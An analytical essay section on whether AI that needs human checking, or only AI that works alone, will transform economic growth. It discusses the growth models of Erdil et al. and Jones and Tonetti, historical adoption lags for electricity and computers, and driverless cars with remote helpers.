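For an economy made up of our example jobs, x is 0.73 and the range is 3.7 to 51. The lower figure is the speedup from Amdahl's law, and the higher one assumes that abundant AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. That is plausible when the two produce different things, since people can watch more films if haircuts stay expensive. But extra drafts can't make up for a missing check, so if every result needs one, output can rise only 3.7-fold however many AI workers there are. A model that treats checking as another human task will therefore overstate what checked AI can do, unless it ties each check to the work being checked.

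The growth model that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built for Epoch AI has the opposite problem. It assumes that computing power determines which tasks AI can automate. The amount of task i that gets done is

L + N, if AI can automate the task
L, if it can't

where L is the number of people working on the task and N is the number of "digital workers", each equivalent to one person. Before the task crosses the threshold, AI adds nothing. Afterwards, people and AI simply add up, and the number of people no longer limits the total.

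Suppose a hundred people do our example job, and with AI drafts to check they could do the work of 370. *GATE* can represent a hundred workers if the task isn't automated, or a hundred plus any number of digital workers if it is. It has no setting in which AI makes the hundred people more productive but the task still requires them. If the modeler classes checked work as not automated, the model leaves out 270 workers' worth of output. If the modeler classes it as automated, the number of people doesn't limit growth in the model, and growth arrives too early.

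Erdil and colleagues mention an alternative in which AI gradually becomes a better substitute for people within each task, and they expect it to give similar predictions. That may be true once AI can do everything. It is less obvious for the years before then, which matter most for whether checked assistants come first.

*GATE* also lets users choose what happens to displaced workers. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI can't do, while in the other setting they never find different work. If checking were one of the remaining tasks, displaced workers could become checkers only under the default setting.

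### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The most detailed argument for slow growth comes from two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for more than a century. In their model, the amount of task i that the economy completes is

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

where K is the machinery and L the labor that firms assign to the task, and a and b measure how productive each is at it. AI counts as machinery. Because the two terms add up, a machine can replace a person at a fixed rate, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. It automates the task when machines become good enough compared with people to justify their cost.

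The tasks then combine into total output:

Y = Z × [sum over all tasks of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Z stands for other improvements in productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes every task a **weak link**, meaning a shortage of any one task limits total output no matter how abundant the others are. If every task but one became unlimited, output would equal the amount of that last task.

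Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted so much work to it that its share would have risen.

With σ this low, the gains from even unlimited AI can look small. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating all cognitive labor with infinite productivity would raise output by only about 18%, if that labor accounts for a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs, citing a related essay by Jones.

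But the 18% assumes that the amount of every other kind of work stays the same, so the people AI replaces don't do anything else. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the same formula would give a gain of 78%. A checked assistant helps mainly by freeing people's time, so a calculation that leaves out that time is a poor guide to what checked AI could add. Jones and Tonetti present the 18% calculation as a warm-up, and their full model lets people move between tasks.

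To find out how fast automation has advanced, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They told it to count a task as automated if it was "performed without human involvement", but to give a percentage when automation was partial. Our example job would presumably score 73%. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

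Jones and Tonetti combine these ratings with official productivity data and infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks to machines. If firms had kept the 1950 division of labor while machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

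If automation proceeded only half as fast as ChatGPT's ratings indicate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Scoring partly automated tasks differently could therefore change the historical estimates behind the forecast.

### Two forecasts from one model

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation, and run the model forward with two rates of machine improvement.

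In the first version, machines keep their historical 3.6-point advantage. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the advantage has been 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In practice, this means growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

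Whether income ever explodes depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, or people always do 3% of tasks. In the last case, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Even if 95% of tasks became infinitely productive, output would rise only about 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3.

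Checking could be one of those last tasks. If the law required a person to approve every medical diagnosis or bank loan forever, and the time this took hardly fell, the economy would be in the 3% case however capable AI became. In the slow forecast, where AI continues the historical pattern, this would make no visible difference for about 75 years, because the three cases follow almost the same path until then. The arrival of AI that needs no checking would therefore be little help in predicting growth this century. In the fast forecast, where AI breaks with the pattern, the paths separate before 2060, so the arrival of such AI would matter within a few decades.

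The numbers have changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the paper. The figures above come from the version of March 29, 2026. A month earlier, the slow forecast put output 19% above trend in 2060, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The blog Bayesian Investor, discussing a later version in July, gives σ as 0.2 and growth in the fast forecast as 13% by 2040. Slides that Jones presented in May include the same 13% and a slow forecast that had barely changed. Despite these revisions, the slow forecast still falls far short of a sharp rise in output, and the fast one still goes well past it.

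The two forecasts differ mainly in how fast machines improve. People disagree about which is closer to the truth partly because they disagree about whether AI is like earlier machines. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, doubts that raw ability is enough, because computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. His slides give the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

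### Does the model leave out people working with AI?

Dominic Coey thinks this kind of model omits much of what makes AI different (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). Coey was responding to an earlier version of the paper, but the March version uses the same basic equations.

One of Coey's objections applies to checked work. The model assumes that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so better AI never makes a person more productive at a task the person still does. Coey suggests that people and AI may instead do bottleneck tasks together, which is closer to the way many people use AI now. Better AI would then raise output on those tasks without first having to replace the people who do them.

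Jones and Tonetti could answer that their model already allows for this if the tasks are small enough. Drafting and checking would then be separate tasks, with AI doing the first and a person the second. The person's output rises because the two tasks complement each other. In our example job, this correctly accounts for the 73 minutes of doing.

The other 27 minutes, spent on checking, are the problem. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they say they chose by introspection. They reason that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. At 0.5% a year, a check that takes 27 minutes now would still take almost 26 minutes in ten years. If automatic tests and AI reviewers shortened it by 10% a year instead, it would take about nine minutes.

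Jones and Tonetti would probably count those savings as automating part of the checking, which is fair. But their forecast then depends on how quickly firms can automate checking. The history of combine harvesters and spot-welding robots is weak evidence about that, because few earlier machines produced work that looked right but was wrong a fifth of the time, and none could help review its own output.

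Coey's second suggestion is to add digital workers as a separate input, so that

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ + dᵢDᵢ

where D is the stock of digital labor, which grows with investment in AI, and d is its productivity at the task. This would relieve the shortage of human labor that holds back growth in the model. But the new term works just like machinery, since people can buy more of it and it substitutes perfectly for labor. It changes the forecast only if digital workers are better than other machines at the remaining tasks, or improve faster. The equation also assumes that their work needs no checking. If each unit of D used up some of L, the extra digital workers would soon run out of people to check them.

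The third suggestion seems stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because they can earn the most there. If checking holds back billions of dollars' worth of AI output, a product that halves the time it takes would be very valuable. But strong incentives don't guarantee success. Hospitals and schools have been expensive bottlenecks for decades, even though many people have tried to make them more productive.

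Coey adds that AI may improve itself faster than it improves other technologies, which a model with a single stock of ideas can't represent. Coey also says that AI could change how productive research is, so parameters fitted to past decades may no longer hold. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" but doesn't offer a rival forecast.

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects all the economically necessary tasks to be automated much sooner. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak links, it argues, σ stops mattering and growth depends on things like energy supply. That follows if AI works without human checks. If people still had to approve the robots' work, they would remain a weak link, and a low σ would still hold back growth after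 the robots could do everything else.

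## Would AI that works alone avoid the long delay of earlier technologies?

In most growth models, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it well and cheaply enough, but real firms are slower. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but American factories got little out of electricity until the 1920s. If firms need as long to benefit from AI, the economy would change decades after both milestones, so we couldn't use either one to predict when.

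Some people who expect rapid change think AI that works alone would avoid most of the delay that earlier technologies faced. A firm has to rearrange its work to use an assistant whose output people must check, but it already has jobs designed for workers who work on their own. An autonomous worker could take one of those jobs with little rearrangement.

### Why electricity and computers took decades

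Electricity and computing are **general-purpose technologies**, meaning that firms use them across most of the economy. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes how slowly electricity spread through US manufacturing. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the capacity for driving machinery. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but passed 50% only in the 1920s. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

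A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts and belts saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. David found that this switch was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that owners had to change how they organized, hired and trained workers, and that industries had to find out by experiment what worked.

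Economists use the term **complementary investment** for this kind of reorganization and for the training, software and rules that a new technology needs. Most of the delay came from this investment. According to the IMF (2025), steam's effect on total growth was also delayed because the industries that used it were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much.

Computers didn't spread much faster than electricity had, although many people assumed they did. David estimates that computers' share of the services US businesses got from all their equipment grew by about 26% a year from 1979 to 1997. The share of factory power that came from motors attached to individual machines had grown at the same rate from 1899 to 1914.

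The personal computer was easy to adopt because firms could put it on a desk and leave the rest of the office unchanged. David thinks this ease is partly why it did so little for productivity at first. Firms started with uses that required the least reorganization, so employees produced better-looking reports and presentations but worked together much as before. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996, almost two percentage points less than in the 1950s and 1960s. If an analyst still writes briefs the old way and uses a chatbot to polish them, her firm may be getting a similarly small part of the benefit AI could provide.

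### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains that complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose the investment firm's ten analysts normally write 4,000 briefs a year. One year, two of them stop writing briefs and redesign the firm's work around AI, while the other eight write 3,200. Official figures show a 20% fall in productivity, because they don't count the new way of working as something the firm produced. Later the ten analysts write 6,000 briefs a year. The figures now credit the whole increase to higher productivity, even though part of it is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

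For one type of equipment, the size of the error is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K)

Here i is spending on the equipment as a share of output, and m is the value a firm builds for each dollar of that spending, including training and reorganization. g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of accumulated capital. If firms spend 1% of output on AI equipment, m is 3, investment grows by 40% a year and capital grows by 20%, then official figures understate growth by 0.4 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than capital, the figures overstate growth. In the long run the two rates converge and the error in growth disappears.

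In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the error for computer hardware and software. Their corrected level of US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those thirteen years. An error of that size matters a lot to economists trying to explain slow growth, but it couldn't hide a doubling of the growth rate.

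In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much unrecorded investment alongside AI would explain the whole slowdown in US growth since the early 2000s, which was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each dollar they spent on AI. The researchers thought this was possible because a dollar of computer equipment had earlier added as much as $12 to a company's market value. They later described AI's effect on the statistics as small but growing.

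### The bypass argument

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that a new general-purpose technology would raise output immediately if firms didn't have to change their processes to use it. People who make the bypass argument think AI that can work alone would require no such changes.

To get the most out of a checked assistant, the investment firm has to decide which briefs the AI should draft and give analysts the time and training to check them. It needs software that compares the figures with the accounts, and a rule about who is responsible when a reviewer misses an error. It also has to find a new way to train junior analysts, who used to learn by writing briefs. An autonomous worker requires much less of this. The firm already has an analyst's job, with a manager, deadlines, an email account and a salary budget, so if an AI can do everything the analyst does, the firm can give it the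 next vacancy.

Aschenbrenner combined this idea with a guess about timing. He expected firms to need "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to build the systems that would make weaker models useful, and the drop-in remote worker might arrive before they finished. Firms would then have used only a little of what the weaker models could do, so the economic value of AI would jump when they brought in the remote worker, an effect he called a "sonic boom". He thought this was plausible but not certain, and accepted that regulation or public choice could slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law.

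A firm that believes Aschenbrenner has a reason to wait. If it expects that in three years AI will fit into its existing jobs, it won't want to reorganize around checked assistants now. The more firms wait, the smaller the gains from checked assistants will be, and the larger the jump when autonomous workers arrive.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares adopting AI with hiring. Companies hire all the time, even though they can't easily tell who will be good and a bad choice is expensive. Patel argues that AI with a person's ability to learn would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies had already learned, and a firm happy with one copy could start another just like it. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants join an economy immediately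 and predicts that AGI will be able to do the same.

Patel calls it "cope" to blame the limited use of AI on the slow spread of technology. He thinks firms don't use AI more because existing models can't do the jobs. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi quotes an earlier version of this claim, in which Patel disagrees with people who think current systems would transform the economy even if progress stopped.

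Patel's explanation is more about learning than checking. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and most jobs include many small tasks like this. A person picks them up while working, but training a model for each one would cost more than it saved.

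The history of the electric motor seems to weaken the bypass argument. Factory owners could replace a steam engine with a motor and change nothing else, but those who did gained little. This was because the motor replaced only the engine. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs, even free power would have cut costs by only 3%. An autonomous worker replaces labor, which costs far more. Work that people can do at a computer accounts for perhaps 22% of all costs in the United States, based on the figures used earlier for the gains from checked AI. If AI did that work for a tenth of the price, costs would fall by about 20% before any reorganization.

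Firms could reorganize after replacing some workers with AI. A reader commenting on *You Better Mechanize* on the forum LessWrong imagines a firm that first replaces the people in a few job titles one for one with AI. It then uses part of the savings to hire people who work out how AI could change the rest of the company. Firms would still need years to get the full benefit, but they wouldn't have to wait for the first large gain.

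### How much is an AI like a new employee?

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents can be drop-in replacements that spare firms the work of evaluation and integration. They don't think better models will shorten the delay much, because many of the obstacles have nothing to do with the models. Some of these obstacles also slow firms down when hiring people, yet firms hire millions of people a year.

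One obstacle is tacit knowledge, the things that people in an organization know but haven't written down. A new analyst learns them over a few months. An AI could do the same if it could learn on the job, which Kapoor and Narayanan described in May 2025 as an open research problem. If developers solve it, AI will have an advantage, since everything one copy learns could be available to every other copy in the firm. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI may have to learn complex work separately in each organization, partly because organizations won't want to share sensitive data.

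Firms control new employees' access to information with passwords and confidentiality agreements, and they could restrict an AI's access in the same way. But using an AI often means sending data to the company that runs it, which privacy rules may forbid hospitals to do. An AI would also need customers' trust, as new employees do. A young accountant who joins an established firm benefits from its reputation, and an AI might too, except where customers particularly want a person.

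Other obstacles are more specific to AI. Employers can infer a lot about a lawyer who has passed the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is very little evidence that it could practice law, because the exam mostly tests what language models are best at. A firm therefore has to test the AI on the firm's own work. They give the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

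In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this kind of testing takes time: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects. The ability to copy an AI, which Patel counts as an advantage, also makes testing more important, because a flaw in a model is repeated in every copy and can do more damage than one worker's poor judgment.

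The law also treats AI differently. Employers are already responsible for most of their employees' mistakes, so an investment firm could probably accept responsibility for an AI's briefs. Medicine is harder. In a second newsletter article, AI as Normal Technology lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons doctors won't hand their decisions to a chatbot. The comparison with immigrants is weaker here too, because foreign-trained doctors often have to requalify before they can practice. Kapoor and Narayanan add that even a very capable AI couldn't replace a medical researcher unless society allowed it to run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't do.

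Rules can also keep old technology in use for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, even though everyone can see the problems this causes.

Physical work limits hiring people as much as it limits AI, but this is easy to miss when AI is compared with a new hire. A company that takes on one more engineer rarely needs a new factory. If a country suddenly had twice as many engineers, it would need more laboratories, machines and materials to make use of them all. Patel and Byrnes describe how easily one worker joins an economy that otherwise stays the same. A jump in national output would require the equivalent of tens of millions of workers to join within a few years, and buildings and equipment would have to expand alongside them. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect the weakest sector to hold back growth in the long run.

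For ordinary office work, the bypass argument holds up reasonably well against these objections. Nobody needs a license to write an investment brief, the firm can test an AI on old briefs whose outcomes it knows, and producing more briefs requires no new buildings. The argument is much weaker for medicine, other licensed professions, and work whose failures take years to appear. It also assumes an AI that can learn a job as a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an AI soon, so they disagree with Patel both about what AI will be able to do and about what firms would do with it.

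### Why small effects now are compatible with a jump later

If AI that works alone avoids the long delay, output could stay close to its usual path for years and then rise quickly. Suppose that firms gain 0.5% of output a year by slowly fitting checked assistants into their work. After eight years, AI that can work alone arrives, and it will eventually make the economy 50% larger than it would have been without any AI. Firms might put it to work in three years, as they would fill vacancies, or they might need twenty, as they did with earlier technologies.

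| Years from now | Gain in output if firms need 3 years | Gain if firms need 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 4% | 4% |
| 11 | 50% | 11% |
| 18 | 50% | 27% |
| 28 | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the economy grows about 13 percentage points a year faster than usual for three years. In the second, AI adds a little under 2 points a year over two decades. The two cases are identical for the first eight years, so nobody could tell from output alone which one they were in. Small effects today are therefore poor evidence that transformation is far away, and no evidence that it is close.

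In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor, agreeing that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on more than the slow start, since their argument is about the steps between a new capability and its use. But they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Both sides can therefore explain a long period of small effects, and it is hard to show that either is wrong while that period lasts.

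The jump in growth also depends on AI becoming able to do many jobs at about the same time. Suppose firms need only three years to adopt AI in each job, but AI becomes able to do different jobs over fifteen years. The whole change then takes eighteen years and adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth, much like the slow case. Aschenbrenner expected a single kind of AI that could do nearly all remote jobs. Patel expected a more gradual arrival, and predicted in December 2025 that developers would improve AI's ability to learn on the job in steps and might need another five to ten years to reach the human level. If that ability does improve in steps, AI that works alone could avoid the long delay in every office without causing a sudden jump in growth.

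### What evidence would tell the two views apart?

New firms would provide a good test of what delays the benefits of AI because they have no old processes to replace. If reorganization causes the delay, firms founded in the last few years should use checked assistants much more thoroughly than their older competitors and take customers from them. If the models' limits cause it, new firms will run into them too and won't have much of an advantage until AI improves. New firms are subject to the same laws as old ones, so if regulation is the main obstacle, they should do well in advertising or software but not in medicine.

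Researchers could also measure how long firms take to adopt AI for a job once it can do that job reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of test. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They write that crossing those thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

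The adoption figures they cite predate that point. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow diffusion in these numbers. Patel could reply that adoption was low because the models of 2024 were not good enough to do most jobs. The ChatGPT figure is harder for him to explain, because those users already had access to a better model and didn't choose it.

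A third test is how much work it takes to fit AI into a firm. In the formula for the J-curve, m should fall toward 1 as AI becomes more like an employee, because each dollar spent on it would need less hidden investment. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If GPT-6 Astra can use a firm's programs as well as Brockman thinks, firms no longer have to pay for one part of integration. But he still expects companies to need guardrails and supervision, which are also complementary investments.

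The rapid rise in business requests to OpenAI's models during 2026 doesn't settle whether AI will avoid the delay, because requests measure how much people use AI, while the electric motor's slow decades concerned what factories gained from it. In the spring, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, still described the effect on labor productivity as uncertain. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but warns that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even the most sophisticated observers expect.

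## What does the gap between driver assistance and driverless cars show?

Cars are an example of both milestones. Millions of cars can steer and brake themselves while a driver watches, and a few thousand carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. This seems to support the view that AI must work alone to transform the economy, because a car that needs watching saves almost no labor.

SAE International, which writes engineering standards, divides driving automation into six levels:

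| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing, in those conditions |
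| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

A Level 2 car is a checked assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision, so it is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 3, the driver can answer email but has to stay in the seat. A taxi company can stop paying drivers only at Level 4, where the car is an autonomous worker within its limits, such as one city in good weather.

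### Why a watched car saves so little

Supervising driver-assistance software on a half-hour trip takes half an hour, the same time as driving. The ratio H/v, the number of workers whose output one checker can handle, is therefore 1. Better software can make the trip safer and less tiring, but the ratio stays at 1 until the driver can leave.

Checking a brief, by contrast, takes a tenth as long as writing one, so the investment firm saves most of its analysts' time long before the AI is reliable, even if they redo every bad brief from scratch:

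| Share of work the AI gets right | Human time saved on briefs, all checked | Human time saved on driving, all watched |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | None |
| 98% | 88% | None |
| 99.9% | 90% | None |

Removing the checker saves all of the human time in driving but only the last tenth in writing briefs, because AI with a checker has already saved the rest. Someone who learned about automation from cars would naturally expect little from AI that needs checking.

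### The march of nines

Removing the driver has taken a long time. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team from 2017 to 2022, attributes this to the "march of nines". In Liang's summary, each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much engineering work as the one before.

Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents nine failures in every hundred attempts, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents fewer than one. If a job requires 99.9999%, engineers whose system works 99% of the time have achieved two of the six nines and have about two-thirds of the work left, even though the system looks nearly finished in a demonstration.

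Small error rates also add up over a long job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a job of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time. That drops to 0.6% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and rises to 99% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time.

Rare failures take a lot of work to fix, partly because they are hard to find. A car that fails once in a hundred miles gives engineers an example every few hours, but one that fails once in a million miles may need a whole fleet to produce a few examples a month. Showing that the car is safe enough also takes a long time. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars kill less often than human drivers, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, by the same calculation that showed the firm needed 352 error-free drafts before it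 could stop checking.

People need much less practice than AI to learn to drive. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that a teenager learns in under 100 hours, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had logged millions of hours by 2025 and was still working up to freeways and snow. A reader replied that learning to drive really takes a person about fifteen years, since nobody lets a baby drive. That seems right, and it suggests that an AI that already understood the world as well as a teenager does might need far fewer examples of each new job.

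### From a demonstration to a service

In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip.

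The service has grown quickly since then. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and expanded from six US metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities by the end of October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in September, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. By November, Waymo was providing over half a million rides a week.

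Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which Waymo's staff can't do. Tesla also offers a similarly branded driver-assistance system that the car's owner must supervise.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", after several had driven into active construction zones and one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides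 in every city. It had already paused them in May after similar incidents, but the cars kept entering construction zones despite its corrections (Nusca, 2026).

A car can therefore be much safer than a person on average and still fail at something most people find easy. Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Nusca interviewed, thinks the public will expect automated cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If employers and regulators apply that standard to office work, AI will have to be much more reliable than an employee before people stop checking its work, and the march of nines will take longer.

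The freeway pauses also show that autonomy doesn't arrive on a single date. Second Thoughts predicts that AI's advantages, such as working all night, will matter little as long as the work depends on people to coordinate it, and that the shift from people using AI as a tool to people watching it work could then come fairly quickly. In driving, the change has been slow and partly reversible, and it has varied by city and type of road. Office software may spread faster because companies don't have to buy a car for each copy.

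Removing the driver did not have a large economic effect right away either. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February 2026, less than 0.01% of the roughly 60 billion that Americans drive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. A forecast that transport would be transformed in October 2020 would have been years too early.

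### Remote helpers

Driverless cars still get human help. When a car encounters a situation its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote worker. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that remote workers at Aurora, a driverless truck company, can only make suggestions, which the truck follows if its software assesses them as safe. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

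Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Its helpers don't monitor the cars but wait for requests, answer in seconds and return to a pool. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo adds that the car usually resolves the question before a helper replies. The helper is more like a senior colleague whom a junior can ask when stuck than a reviewer who reads every brief. This works only if the car can detect that it needs help, and the cars that drove into construction zones may not have detected a problem.

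Remote helpers can also be wrong. According to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. But California collects some of this information, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in the state, and its cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or about once every 25 rides or 206 miles.

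The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so over these two quarters the need for people stayed proportional to the distance driven, as Liang's model predicts. That distance includes the 47.9% of miles that the cars drove without a passenger. Waymo told Markey that its cars have needed help much less often per mile over the years. At Motional, another driverless car company, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after engineers taught the cars to get around them. The remaining requests presumably have more varied causes, as we would expect from the march of nines.

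### What a ride costs in labor

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. The labor cost of these arrangements is

cost per ride = hourly cost of a helper / (cars per helper × rides per car per hour)

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver or a helper costs $25 an hour and a car in service completes two rides an hour.

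| Arrangement | Cars per person | Labor cost per ride | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver in every car | 1 | $12.50 | None |
| China's earlier rule | 3 | $4.17 | 67% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | $0.29 | 98% |

The last row makes Waymo look too good, because the 3,000 vehicles include some that are parked or charging. Keeping 70 helpers on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week at the time, so each ride used 1.8 minutes of a helper's time, which costs about 74 cents. That is equivalent to one helper for every 17 busy cars, and it still saves 94% of the driver's cost. Cleaners, mechanics and other staff add to the cost, and Waymo calls its remote helpers a relatively small part of the workforce that supports its cars.

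One person looking after three cars achieves two-thirds of the possible labor saving. So even in driving, most of the saving can come from AI that still needs help, as long as it doesn't need that help immediately. The driver of a Level 2 car may have to grab the wheel within a second, so one driver can't look after two cars. Once a car can stop safely and wait for an answer, its helper can attend to other cars.

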